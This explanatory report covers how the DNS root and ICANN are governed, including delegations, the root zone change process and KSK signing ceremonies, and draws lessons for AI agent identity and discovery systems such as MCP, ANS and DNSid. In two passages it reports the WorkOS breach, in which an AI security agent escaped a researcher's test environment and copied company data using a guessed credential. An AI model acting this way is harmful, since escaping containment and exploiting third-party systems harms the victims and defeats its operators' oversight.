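# Governing the internet root: lessons for AI agent infrastructure

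## What the internet root is and who runs it

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory. It turns names that people can remember, such as www.example.com, into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. At the top of the directory is the root zone, a single list of the servers that are responsible for each top-level domain (TLD), the last part of a name, such as .com or .fr. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates the list under rules that companies, engineers, governments and internet users make together.

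Companies and standards groups are now building similar shared systems that name AI agents, identify their owners, help others find the agents and cut off those that misbehave. Whoever runs these systems may gain the kind of power that the root's managers have over names. People have several decades of experience with that power from running the root.

### One lookup, step by step

When someone types www.netnod.se into a laptop's browser, the laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that the user's internet provider or employer usually runs. A resolver with no stored answers works through the name from right to left. Netnod, a Swedish organisation that operates one of the root servers, explains the process using its own address. The resolver first queries a root server, which has no record of netnod.se but replies with the addresses of the servers for .se, Sweden's country domain. The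 resolver then queries one of those, which replies with the addresses of the servers for netnod.se. One of the netnod.se servers supplies the IP address for www.netnod.se, 192.71.80.109, and the resolver returns it to the laptop, which can now connect.

A root zone entry that assigns a top-level domain to a named manager is called a delegation. The manager of .se in turn assigns netnod.se to its holder, who decides what www.netnod.se points to. The people who manage the root zone therefore keep only a short list of top-level domains, with no record of the millions of names below them.

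Resolvers also store answers, and may keep those from the root for up to two days. The twelve organisations that run the root servers estimate in their joint *FAQ* that typically less than 1% of queries require a new contact with the root. Even so, ICANN has put the root's traffic at over 70 billion queries a day. Because resolvers store answers, a short outage at the root barely affects users. The most recent partial disruption that the operators list was in 2016, and nobody reported errors visible to ordinary users. A wrong or missing entry in the list is more serious, since it reaches every resolver as the old answers expire.

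A resolver cannot look up the root, because every lookup starts there. Its software comes with the root servers' addresses built in, and whoever runs the resolver can change them.

### Why the list must be the same for everyone

The Internet Architecture Board, the committee of engineers that looks after the internet's overall design, made the classic argument for a single root in a short memo, *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (2000). The Board reasoned that a name is useful because one person can pass it to another without changing its meaning. DNS software cannot choose between conflicting definitions of a name, so it accepts the first set of records it finds. With two public roots, two people who click on the same link could reach different websites, whatever the page's author intended.

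The Board also considered whether rival authorities could share one domain. For instance, one could take names with an odd number of characters and the other names with an even number. But both would have to accept that rule in advance, and a single root already provides a single set of rules.

ICANN's *The Domain Name System*, an old explanatory page, makes the same case with the example of an email to Aunt Sally, which should reach her whether it is sent from home or from work, and never reach somebody else's Uncle Juan. ICANN has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but the page also gives the main qualification to it, which is that anyone can set up an alternative root, a rival root zone that computers can use instead of the common one. Many people have done so. New.net, for example, offered extra top-level domains this way, but the great majority of internet users could not reach them.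 The engineering argument thus shows that people who want to reach each other must use the same list, but not that the list must be ICANN's. The Internet Architecture Board came close to this point when it observed that every resolver in effect delegates the top of the tree to root servers of its own choice. ICANN's list prevails because nearly everyone already uses it, and a single network that leaves loses contact with the rest.

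### Who does what

ICANN coordinates policy for the whole system. It decides, for example, whether to admit new generic top-level domains (gTLDs) such as .org or .shop, and it signs contracts with the organisations that run them. ICANN describes its role as very limited in *Domain Name Industry*, its guide for people who register names, and disclaims responsibility for website content, spam, online gambling and data protection.

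The record-keeping is called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The functions cover domain names, internet addresses and the protocol numbers that software needs to interoperate. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an ICANN affiliate, has performed them since 2016. Managers of top-level domains send PTI their requests to change entries in the root zone.

Verisign, the American company that runs .com and .net, is the root zone maintainer. It produces the root zone file, signs it cryptographically so that resolvers can detect a forged copy, and publishes it at least once a day. According to CircleID's *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*, Verisign has done this since 1993, first for US government bodies and now for ICANN.

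Twelve root server operators then serve the file to the world from thousands of sites. The official list, IANA's *Root Name Servers*, has thirteen entries, lettered A to M, because Verisign runs two. The other operators are an assortment that nobody would design today:

- three arms of the US government (NASA, the Department of Defense and the US Army)
- two American universities (Maryland and Southern California)
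- ICANN itself, the network company Cogent and the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium
- three organisations outside the United States (Netnod in Sweden, RIPE NCC in the Netherlands and the WIDE Project in Japan).

These operators have no say over what the list contains. Netnod's *DNS root server FAQ* states that Netnod cannot control the content of the root zone, and every root server holds exactly the same copy. The operators have also committed to serving the zone complete and unmodified to everyone. If a government writes to ask them to block a country or a top-level domain, its request may be "politely declined or ignored", according to their *FAQ*. Because twelve independent organizations publish the root zone, censoring it through them would require all twelve to cooperate. The content comes from one source, however, so a change there reaches everyone.

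Below the root, each top-level domain has a registry that keeps the database of names under it and sets the rules for registering them. Registries for generic domains work under contract with ICANN. Country-code domains (ccTLDs) have their own managers, such as DENIC for Germany's .de and auDA for Australia's .au, which set their policies locally. Most people deal only with a registrar, a company that sells names to the public on the registries' behalf. More than a thousand registrars hold ICANN accreditation.

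New registries are rare, and companies compete hard for them. In 2026 ICANN took applications for new generic domains for the first time since 2012. *How internet domain addresses are controlled* (Coleman, 2026) reports that ICANN received 1,615 applications from 481 applicants, and that ten companies, including Meta and OpenAI, applied for .agent.

### From one man's list to ICANN

For much of the internet's early history, one person, the University of Southern California computer scientist Jon Postel, looked after these records. A footnote in ICANN's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* calls him "the original IANA", and his authority rested mostly on the trust of other engineers. This informal arrangement suited a research network better than a commercial one. ICANN was founded in 1998 and took over the IANA work from the university. It did the work under a contract with the US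 government, whose officials checked each change to the root zone before Verisign made it. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, when stewardship passed to the "global multistakeholder community", according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*.

### What "multistakeholder" means

In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers, civil society, users and governments make the rules together, and no government has the final say.

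In a treaty body such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, only states can be full members and vote on treaties. Companies and campaign groups may attend and speak, but decisions do not need their consent. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, cites the UN Convention on Cybercrime as a recent example, in which governments overlooked civil society groups' warnings about surveillance and rights even though the groups could take part on fairly open terms.

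If one company ran the root as a product, it would answer to its owners. Its customers could complain about a rule or try to go elsewhere, but they would have no part in writing the rules.

ICANN has neither member states nor shareholders. Working groups drawn from the different constituencies draft its policies, and a board of directors adopts them. Governments advise the board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) but cannot simply order it to act.

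Fewer people take part than the description suggests. In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, recalls that the committee meant to represent ordinary users had trouble interesting them, since domain names are hardly central to most people's work or lives. Dyson stayed involved for years as an advocate for that committee. Speed is another weak point. At ICANN's October 2025 meeting in Dublin, the Stimson Center found participants unsure whether a consensus process can keep pace with fraud networks that move quickly from one domain to the next.

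### Agents, agent infrastructure and control points

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) provides the standard definitions on the AI side. It describes AI agents as "AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". While a chatbot deals only with its user, an agent also acts on the outside world on someone's behalf, by calling software tools, filling in forms, spending money or dealing with other agents. Unlike conventional software, it can work from loose instructions.

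Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents deal with everything around them. This excludes the computing power and memory that an agent needs to run. In their comparison with road safety, training an AI model to behave well is like teaching people to drive, and agent infrastructure is like traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. They think that agents will need both, because agents from many developers will meet each other and no one developer can train them all.

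They propose three functions for this infrastructure. It can attribute actions to an agent and to the person or firm behind it, using agent IDs and certificates. It can govern interactions, for example through a common language for agents or a separate way for them to access a website. And it can help people respond when something goes wrong, by reporting incidents or undoing an agent's actions.

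A recent case shows why AI agents need attribution. On 30 October 2026, an intruder took a large batch of data from a system used by the sales staff at WorkOS, a login software company. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. The agent had nothing identifying who was responsible for it, and WorkOS found out only because the researcher read its first notice and wrote to the company.

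A control point is a place where one body can grant, refuse or withdraw something AI agents need and cannot easily get elsewhere. The idea predates today's agents. In *Control point analysis*, Clark (2012) asked which actors can directly control how the internet as a whole works, what options they have, and how others can influence them.

A flight booking shows how a control point could arise. A traveller asks an agent to find and buy a cheap ticket. Before taking payment, the airline's system looks up the agent's ID and checks a certificate confirming that a real customer has authorised the purchase. The agent also needs some assurance that it has reached the airline and not a convincing imitation, a danger that Sine (2026) stresses in *AI agents still have a trust problem*. The issuer of the certificate could then revoke it. Revocation means withdrawing a name, certificate or registry entry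 so that others stop trusting or finding its holder. The agent would still run as before, but the airline would turn it away. If the traveller can get another certificate from a competing issuer within minutes, little harm is done. If every airline accepts certificates only from that one issuer, the issuer can decide whose agents may book flights.

Chan and colleagues regard this sort of leverage largely as a benefit, since an agent that nobody will deal with can do less damage. They compare it to a browser's warning about an insecure website. But they also note that a dominant developer could build an ID or reputation system that does not recognise its competitors' agents, and that once everyone has adopted a protocol, anyone who leaves it loses contact with the rest. The root zone creates the same dependence, because a country or company that wants a top-level domain the whole internet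 can reach has to get it listed there.

People compare the two systems because both depend on a shared record that strangers consult before dealing with each other, and whoever keeps the record can leave someone out. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and helped develop a naming standard for agents, argues that DNS has already solved this problem. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025), a survey of early agent registries, attributes the resilience of DNS to open, multistakeholder governance and recommends community control for agents too.

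## Which parts of AI agent infrastructure could become control points

AI agents today have several separate systems rather than a root zone, and how much power each would give its operator depends largely on technical details.

### Connecting agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released it in November 2024. For example, a firm that wants an AI assistant to manage its staff calendar can run a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the available actions, such as finding a free slot or adding a meeting, in a standard format. Any agent that supports MCP can request the list, pick an action and send the details. The server then carries out the action and returns the result. Without a common format, developers would need a new connector for every pairing of assistant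 and tool.

Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with the protocol. Download counts include automatic rebuilds of the same program, so the number of developers is much smaller.

Anyone can implement the published MCP specification without permission. Its maintainers can change the rules for everyone but cannot switch off a particular agent.

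The official MCP registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, lists servers and explains how to reach or install them, but does not host their software. Publishers must show that they control the name they list under, through either an account on the code-hosting site GitHub or a domain name. The maintainers can remove entries that are malicious, impersonate someone else or are spam. A server still works after its entry is removed, and anyone who knows its address can connect. Other companies can also copy the list to build their own catalogues. Removal therefore hurts a publisher only to the extent that popular AI products refuse tools from outside the list, and the makers of those products decide whether to do so.

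### What the WorkOS breach exposed

Neither MCP nor Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents to communicate with each other, establishes whose agent is calling, as Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*.

The WorkOS break-in shows why this matters. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), an intruder first got into an internal sales tool on 25 October, and nobody noticed until 30 October, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. By then the intruder had finished copying records in bulk, including contact details and summaries of sales calls. WorkOS cut off public access to the tool and replaced credentials. On 2 November it published a first notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), which included its observations on AI-assisted attacks. Two days later Arghire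 (2026) covered the case in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, an article about hackers who use AI tools.

The researcher whose agent had escaped during cybersecurity benchmark tests contacted the company between 3 and 5 November and supplied request details and timestamps. WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched these against the logs.

An agent ID would not have fixed the vulnerability. WorkOS blames four faults in its own tool: anyone on the internet could reach it, it accepted a predictable credential meant for developers, it did not limit requests, and the company's monitoring missed the activity. An agent that has escaped a test and guessed a credential is also unlikely to present an ID that nobody has asked for. IDs help only if services reject agents without one, and that requirement would give ID issuers their power.

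### One agent in the Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to a domain name. It began at GoDaddy, and the Linux Foundation took it on as a project on 10 November 2026, with eleven supporting organisations and a specification in seven documents. The project's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, still labels these as drafts. Courtney and colleagues, who include engineers from GoDaddy and Cisco, wrote the April 2026 version.

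Acme controls the domain support.example.com and runs version 1.5.0 of its agent there. The agent's full name, ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com, combines a fixed prefix, the version number and the domain. Whenever Acme changes the agent's code, it must register a new version. Without this rule, a company could pass a security audit and then secretly swap the software behind the same name.

To register, Acme applies to a registration authority, the body that admits agents to the system. It supplies the domain, the version, at least one address where the agent receives requests, and a request for a certificate. To confirm that Acme controls the domain, the authority asks it to place a particular value in its DNS records or on its web server, then checks that the value appears. Websites already go through the same automatic check to get security certificates.

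Acme gets two certificates. A public certificate authority, one that web browsers already trust, issues the server certificate for support.example.com. A private certificate authority, which works on the registration authority's behalf, issues the identity certificate, which contains the full name with the version number. ANS needs the private authority because industry rules forbid public ones to put names of this form in their certificates. Acme generates its own secret keys, and the registration authority never handles them.

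The registration authority then enters the registration in a public log that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. Hash functions protect the log by turning any piece of data into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data changes. The operator fingerprints every entry, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top fingerprint represents the whole log. It signs and publishes this top fingerprint. To prove that Acme's entry is one of *n* entries, the operator supplies only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, about log₂ *n* of them. A billion entries require 30 fingerprints, less than a kilobyte in total. Anyone can combine these with Acme's entry and check that the result matches the signed fingerprint. A similar proof shows that a later version of the log only adds entries to the earlier one.

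If the same company runs both the registration authority and the log, it could still forge an entry with no independent check. Courtney and colleagues propose countering this by publishing the log's top fingerprint on an outside ledger that the company doesn't control.

Finally, Acme adds DNS records the authority has prepared. These list the protocols the agent supports, link to its log entry and include a fingerprint of its server certificate.

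When another company's agent wants to deal with Acme's, it can choose among three levels of checking, depending on how much is at stake. Bronze checks only the server certificate, as a browser would. Silver also compares the certificate with the fingerprint in DNS, and Gold adds a check of the log. Acme's server can in turn demand the visiting agent's identity certificate and check it against the private certificate authority.

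The agent can lose its standing in several ways. If Acme retires it, the authority revokes its registration and certificates. Under the draft's targets, the public status lists should show a revoked identity certificate within five minutes. The authority must also revoke the registration if it detects that the domain has passed to someone else, and it does the same if the domain lapses and the control check keeps failing.

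A milder sanction, suppression, applies when the agent's live records stop matching the log. Independent monitors can report the mismatch, but the authority must not act on one monitor's report alone and must check the evidence itself. If it confirms the mismatch, it publishes a suppression notice, and search services that follow the log drop the agent from their listings. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation.

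Courtney and colleagues' motivating example is a payment agent that has to decide whether to wire $50,000 to a supplier that may be an impostor at a look-alike address. Basic registration does not prevent that fraud, because a criminal who controls the look-alike domain can pass the domain check, collect both certificates and get a genuine log entry. Proof of the organisation behind the domain, such as a Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for companies), would help, but ANS makes it optional. Basic registration does add a permanent public trace, which WorkOS lacked.

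ANS also does not assess agents' conduct. Its registration authority establishes who an agent is, and the project leaves each application to decide what the agent may do. The software has lagged behind the design. CircleID reports that a June 2026 review by the Cloud Security Alliance found that the reference implementation contained only mock cryptography for demonstration.

### Lighter and heavier identity schemes

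DNSid has a narrower scope than ANS. It comes from Identity Digital, a registry company that says it operates more than 34 million domains. Identity Digital moved the work into a new company, Known, in September 2026. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, sits on the project's advisory board.

Under DNSid, an agent gets a domain name, and its owner publishes one signed text record beneath it. This is meant to let anyone who encounters the agent identify the organisation accountable for it, even if the agent has since been retired or its keys have changed. *DNSid* (2026) argues for staying inside DNS because organisations already use domain names to secure websites and authenticate email, whereas a separate naming system would need its own trust root and its backers would have to persuade everyone to adopt it.

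The German newsletter Domain Brief describes another lightweight scheme in *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*. The scheme, designed by Mark Jeftovic and Elliot Noss, the former head of the registrar Tucows, has no central registration body. The agent signs its request, the recipient finds the matching public key in DNS, and an identity service confirms who the operator is. That service must disclose how it verifies operators.

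*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) instead copies the whole structure of the domain industry. A governance authority like ICANN would set policy, accredit the other participants and handle disputes. Registry operators like Verisign would keep the databases. Competing registrars would enrol agents and sell them short names such as @clawdia.

Drake's identities are based on hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a manufacturer-certified secret key that nobody can copy out. The registrar checks the chip, and the registry operator checks that no other registrar has already enrolled it. A thousand hardware-backed identities would therefore require a thousand devices, which makes large-scale impersonation expensive. Agents without such a chip could still join at a lower level of trust.

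An identity in this system is permanent. Drake calls the registry "a birth certificate office, not a police department". The system's operators can disable a short name or cut the link to a stolen device, and outside services can stop trusting a particular registrar, but the identity and its reputation remain. Permanence could be harsher than revocation for an agent with a bad record, because the agent cannot start again on the same device.

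DNSid and Drake's registry are both proposals, published as Internet-Drafts. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most of the internet's technical standards, and it lapses after six months unless its authors update it. Drake's April draft was set to expire on 31 October 2026, and CircleID noted that DNSid's would lapse before the IETF's first meeting after November. The only implementation of Drake's registry is 1id.com, Drake's own service.

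### Finding agents

DNS-AID lets a company use its own domain as a directory of its agents. Infoblox, which sells DNS products, developed it, and the Linux Foundation (2026) adopted it in May. A company publishes DNS records under its domain that list its agents and MCP servers, and other agents find them with ordinary DNS queries. An agent can use DNS-AID to find out where to connect, and ANS to help decide whether to trust what it finds there. GoDaddy backs both and describes them as complementary.

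Verisign proposes two new kinds of DNS record. An AIDISCA record would link an agent's domain name to the details needed to reach it, including its protocol, capabilities, address and certificate data. An AIINDEX record would list where AIDISCA records exist under a domain, so a visitor who knows only example.com could find all its agents.

The domain industry has a commercial interest in agents using domain names, since this could bring it more customers. The gain may be limited, because a company can name any number of agents under a domain it already owns.

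Domain Brief lists several further drafts for naming or finding agents through DNS, and notes that many other proposals do not use DNS. The IETF has tried to bring some order to the field through an effort called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN). At an exploratory session in Vienna in July 2026, the security engineer Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve an easy problem that suits DNS and "have no plan to solve anything difficult", according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

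The IETF charter *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) partly supports this. It limits the group to how a client learns basic public facts about an agent, such as its type, address and protocol. The group will cover discovery on a local network such as a shop's, within a single organisation, and between organisations that already have a trust relationship over the internet. The charter excludes managing agents' identities, evaluating whether to trust them, and indexing or searching for them across the wider internet.

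Supporters see the narrow scope as a strength. In the August comments on the charter published by the IETF (2026), Charles Eckel approved of leaving identity and authorisation to other groups, one of which was already adopting a draft on those topics.

DAWN had an approved charter by 22 October, so the IETF meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November was its first as a formal working group. It entered that meeting with an agreed scope and a list of documents to write, but no protocol. The IETF has not yet chosen among the competing ways to find agents, and DAWN will not choose among the identity schemes.

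### Four questions for each layer

Whether a system could become a control point depends on whether everyone has to use the same one, whether its operator can shut someone out, how hard it is to leave, and whether it uses domain names and therefore depends on the existing root.

| System | Must it be unique? | Can its operator exclude? | How costly is leaving? | Does it inherit the DNS root? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
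| MCP specification | No, but a common version saves work | No | High, since connectors need rewriting | Only where servers use web addresses |
| Official MCP registry | No, others can copy it | Yes, by removing an entry | Low while AI products accept unlisted servers | Partly, through publishers' domain names |
| Agent Name Service | Names must be, registration authorities need not be | Yes, by refusing, suppressing or revoking | Depends on whether services trust another authority | Yes |
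| DNSid | Only the names | Not directly | Low unless services require it | Yes |
| DNS-AID and Verisign's records | Only the names | Not directly | Low unless others search no other way | Yes |
| Drake's registry | Yes, within the shared namespace | Yes, through accreditation and lists of approved hardware | High, since reputation builds up there | Not in the shared namespace |

Drake's registry would come closest to a second root. A scheme that uses domain names doesn't need a new system to keep identities unique, because DNS already ensures that nobody else can hold support.example.com. Drake's shared namespace needs a new common database, since registrars with separate records could not tell that someone had enrolled the same chip twice. The governance authority would also decide which hardware makers count. If it dropped one, that company's devices could no longer support a hardware-backed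 identity, even if their owners had done nothing wrong. Drake also lets a company issue identities under its own domain, outside the shared system and without any governance authority, but other services would then have to decide whether to accept them.

In ANS, the danger is that the list of trusted issuers becomes a control point. Its backers stress that it is decentralised, and in the June announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), Infoblox's Wei Chen promised "no proprietary namespace and no gatekeeper". But Courtney and colleagues themselves call the registration authority and the log "chokepoints". They respond that any organisation may run either one, so agents could choose among competing authorities.

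That answer works only if services recognise the competitors. A service can verify Acme's identity certificate only if it has installed the root certificate of the private authority that issued it. In the early phase, the ANS developer kit installs the root certificate of a single founding authority. Later, a "Federation Registry" would supply the kit with a bundle covering every registration authority that complies with the rules. Whoever controlled that bundle could cut off every agent registered with an authority by removing that authority from it.

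The April draft leaves the rules for that power, including name allocation, fees, dispute arbitration and control of the root certificates, to a future paper. It suggests a standards body modelled on the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules. GoDaddy already runs an ANS registry and gives the agents in it an "ANS-verified" badge, according to TechRadar's *Feeling swamped by all the different AI agent names?*

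Acme could switch authorities fairly easily if services trusted both. It would keep its domain and any reputation that others had attached to the domain. An outage at the authority would do limited harm, much like a short outage at the root, because existing agents could keep dealing with each other until their certificates expired. Deliberate exclusion would be more serious than an outage.

Agent builders who rely on domain names don't have to create a new institution to allocate names, but their agents are exposed to decisions that have nothing to do with them. If a registrar or registry suspends example.com, the agents under it lose their addresses, and under ANS they eventually lose their registrations too, even if nobody in the ANS system has decided that they did anything wrong. A company with thousands of agents under one domain could lose all of them at once. Removing a top-level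 domain from the root would have the same effect on every agent named under it. The Silver check also depends on the root, because it needs DNS records whose signatures resolvers verify through a chain that starts there.

One company can control both an agent's domain name and its registration. GoDaddy, for example, sells domain names and runs an ANS registry, so it could take away either one from a customer who uses it for both.

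Within discovery, concentration seems most likely in internet-wide search. Discovery looks the least dangerous in the table because each company publishes its own records, but DNS-AID helps only those who already know which domain to ask about. A traveller's agent that wants any airline with seats to Lisbon needs a search service, and a dominant service could rank an airline low or leave it out. Courtney and colleagues hope that competing services will build their own indexes from the public log, which anyone may try to do. But DAWN is staying out of internet-wide search, so no common rules for it are in prospect.

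### Whether AI has a root at all

Commentators on the ICANN comparison disagree about whether AI has anything like a root. McElroy raised the question, and Mok answered that nobody wants a single AI.

The answer is persuasive as far as AI models go. A domain name has to lead to the same place for everyone, so people have a reason to want one list. They have no such reason to want one model, and many to want several. Two assistants can answer the same question differently without breaking anything, and a company that dislikes one developer's model can switch to another's. There is no central record of models that everyone must consult.

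Agents could come to depend on a single identity or discovery system even if they run on thousands of different models. An airline that receives a booking request may not care which model is behind it, but it does need to know whom to hold responsible. If each airline, bank and shop accepted different credentials, every agent would have to carry dozens. Businesses would save money by accepting the same few, and developers would register wherever most businesses looked. A root could emerge this way without anyone deciding to create one.

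So far this is a forecast. The number of rival proposals is evidence against it, and ANS's early users include other discovery projects rather than the many ordinary services whose acceptance would give ANS power. Agent identity could instead end up with a few separate lists, as website certificates have. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each maintain their own list of certificate issuers to trust, and no body has authority over all four. If even one of them drops an issuer, many visitors to the websites of that issuer's customers will see warnings, so the issuer loses much of its value to them. For agents, a few large AI or cloud companies could take the place of the browser makers.

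## How a change reaches the root, and what its manager may not decide

A browser maker can drop a certificate issuer from its trusted list on its own, but a change to the root zone passes through several organisations, which makes it harder for any one of them to abuse the root zone. ICANN's bylaws add another safeguard by limiting what ICANN may decide.

### One change, step by step

Suppose the manager of .se replaces one of the servers that answer for Sweden's domain. The root zone still lists the old server, so the manager logs in to IANA's online system and requests a new entry. The staff at PTI then work through seven steps, according to IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013):

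1. They check that the request is complete and clear.
2. They test the new server against IANA's technical requirements and send any faults back to the manager to fix.
3. They ask the domain's registered contacts to agree to the change.
4. They review the request by hand against any special obligations and known regulatory requirements.
5. They consider whether the request would in effect hand the domain to someone else. If so, they treat it as a redelegation, which has to meet separate criteria.
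6. They repeat the technical tests, in case a new fault has appeared in the meantime.
7. They put the change into effect.

These checks establish that the request is genuine and that the domain will still work afterwards. The staff never consider what people publish under .se.

PTI sends a change request to Verisign rather than editing the live list itself. Verisign keeps the underlying database, as an engineer noted on the mailing list of NANOG (2024), a North American network operators' group. It enters the new server, produces a new root zone file, signs it and sends it to the twelve root server operators. They copy the file to their sites, and resolvers pick up the new entry as their stored copies expire.

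Verisign works under ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* (2016), which the two organisations renewed in October 2024 for another eight years. It must report its performance against agreed targets every month. If the internet community is unhappy with Verisign, it can use a consensus process to make ICANN move the work to another provider. ICANN's *Root Zone Maintainer Agreement (RZMA)* has allowed this since the end of the first three years. Nobody has similar power over the root server operators. The engineers on the NANOG list agreed that none of IANA, ICANN or Verisign has the authority to remove one.

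### The signing key and its ceremonies

An attacker could still alter a correct entry on its way to a user. DNSSEC (DNS Security Extensions) guards against this with digital signatures. The holder of a secret key computes a signature from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has changed the data since.

The root uses two key pairs. Verisign holds the zone signing key and uses it whenever it publishes the list. ICANN holds the key signing key (KSK) and uses it only to sign the set of public keys, including Verisign's. Resolvers that check signatures keep a copy of the KSK's public half, called a trust anchor. They can use it to verify Verisign's key, then use that key to verify the root zone's entry for .se, and continue the same way down to www.netnod.se.

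ICANN could replace a stolen Verisign key fairly quickly, but a stolen KSK would be much worse because the thief could make a forged root zone pass every check. ICANN therefore keeps the KSK offline and uses it only in ceremonies that outsiders attend. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends IANA the public keys that need signatures for the next calendar quarter (CircleID, 2023).

The KSK sits inside hardware security modules, devices that can sign data without releasing the key. *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes how staff and outsiders share access. One safe holds the modules, and another holds deposit boxes containing the smartcards that activate them. Each box needs two physical keys, one kept by IANA and the other by a crypto officer. Each site has seven of these officers, none affiliated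 with IANA, ICANN or Verisign, and at least three must take part. Two more people open the safes, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*.

The three-of-seven rule is a compromise between security and reliability. The ceremony can go ahead even if four officers are ill or stranded, but a thief would have to win over three officers as well as the staff who open the safes.

The officers also act as witnesses. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of them describes checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags and watching the whole signing process. External auditors attend too. IANA (2026) announced in June the sixteenth consecutive KSK audit without an exception.

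### The 2024–2026 key change

ICANN has replaced the KSK only twice since Verisign and ICANN first signed the root in 2010. Replacing it is difficult because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new trust anchor, and nobody knows exactly which ones have it.

ICANN planned the first change for October 2017. Some resolvers had recently started to report which keys they held, but their reports made little sense. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, by engineers from Verisign and ICANN, some resolvers listed keys that had never been used for the root. Others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old one at another, possibly because several machines shared one address. ICANN postponed the change for a year to investigate, and it went through in October 2018 with few problems.

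IANA now aims to change the key about every three years. The second change came eight years after the first, and ICANN (2026) attributes the delay to the pandemic and then to new signing hardware. IANA generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it for KSK-2024, which it generated a year later. It published KSK-2024 in the root zone on 11 January 2025, giving resolvers 21 months to adopt it.

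The new key, KSK-2024, began signing the root on 11 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC. ICANN reported on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned, though it was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the root zone on 22 March, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

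Some equipment failed despite the long notice. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a year-old router running the manufacturer's latest software, which was released on 31 August and held only the old trust anchor. On 12 October Reddit's main site still loaded through the router, but its images and two unrelated websites did not. Other sites worked normally at the time of the test, so the missing key looked like an intermittent fault. The makers of an unofficial version of the router's software had added the new key in February.

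That was one router and one user, but Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites similar reports. An administrator wrote on a forum that older Ubuntu Linux servers could no longer look up signed domains and that emails were stuck. But by the Tuesday after the change, the mailing list where DNS operators discuss faults had no reports about it.

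Services that deal with agents will also have to keep their lists of trusted issuers up to date. Under ANS, a service whose list lacked a new registration authority would reject honest agents, much as the router rejected valid websites. A list that still included a corrupt authority would be more dangerous, because the service would keep accepting impostors and nobody would see an error message. ICANN could allow 21 months for a planned change, but the managers of an agent system might have to drop a corrupt authority within hours.

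IANA prepares for emergencies by publishing each new key long before the key is needed. The next key change will be harder, because ICANN also wants to switch to a different signature algorithm. Under the proposal that ICANN (2026) put out for comment, the old and new keys would both sign the root for about two years.

### What the split prevents

Dividing the work protects the root well against forgery. If a root server operator altered the list, its signatures would no longer match, and any resolver that checks them would reject it. ICANN's staff cannot use the KSK without officers from outside the organization, and Verisign cannot keep signing indefinitely with keys that ICANN has not endorsed.

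The officers at the ceremonies approve keys but do not vote on the entries in the root zone. Between ceremonies, Verisign could use its own key to sign a root zone with changes nobody had requested, and resolvers would accept it. Verisign has strong reasons not to, since the zone is public and the manager of a missing domain would complain at once. The cryptography would not prevent this, so the protection comes from publicity and the contract.

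The split would also do little to stop a bad decision that staff reached through the normal procedure. If PTI wrongly approved a change, Verisign would enter and sign it, and the operators would serve it unmodified, as they have promised. The US government used to check each change, but nobody took over that job when its contract ended in 2016.

Agent systems could use similar ceremonies for their most sensitive record, the list of registration authorities that everyone trusts. The list would be short and rarely change, and one wrong entry could affect a great many agents. Its managers could also go further than ICANN and have outsiders approve each change to the list. For instance, removing an authority could require agreement from several of its competitors. Registering and revoking individual agents would need a much faster process, because it would be impractical to assemble three officers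 and two safe controllers every time a company updates its software.

### How long a removed name keeps working

Because resolvers may keep a delegation for up to 48 hours, a domain that leaves the root disappears gradually. Suppose that at noon on Monday Verisign publishes a list that omits a top-level domain. A resolver that fetched the domain's entry at 11:59 can use it until 11:59 on Wednesday. Its users will probably notice nothing, because the domain's own servers are still running. A resolver that first requests the entry at 12:01 will get a reply that the domain does not exist.

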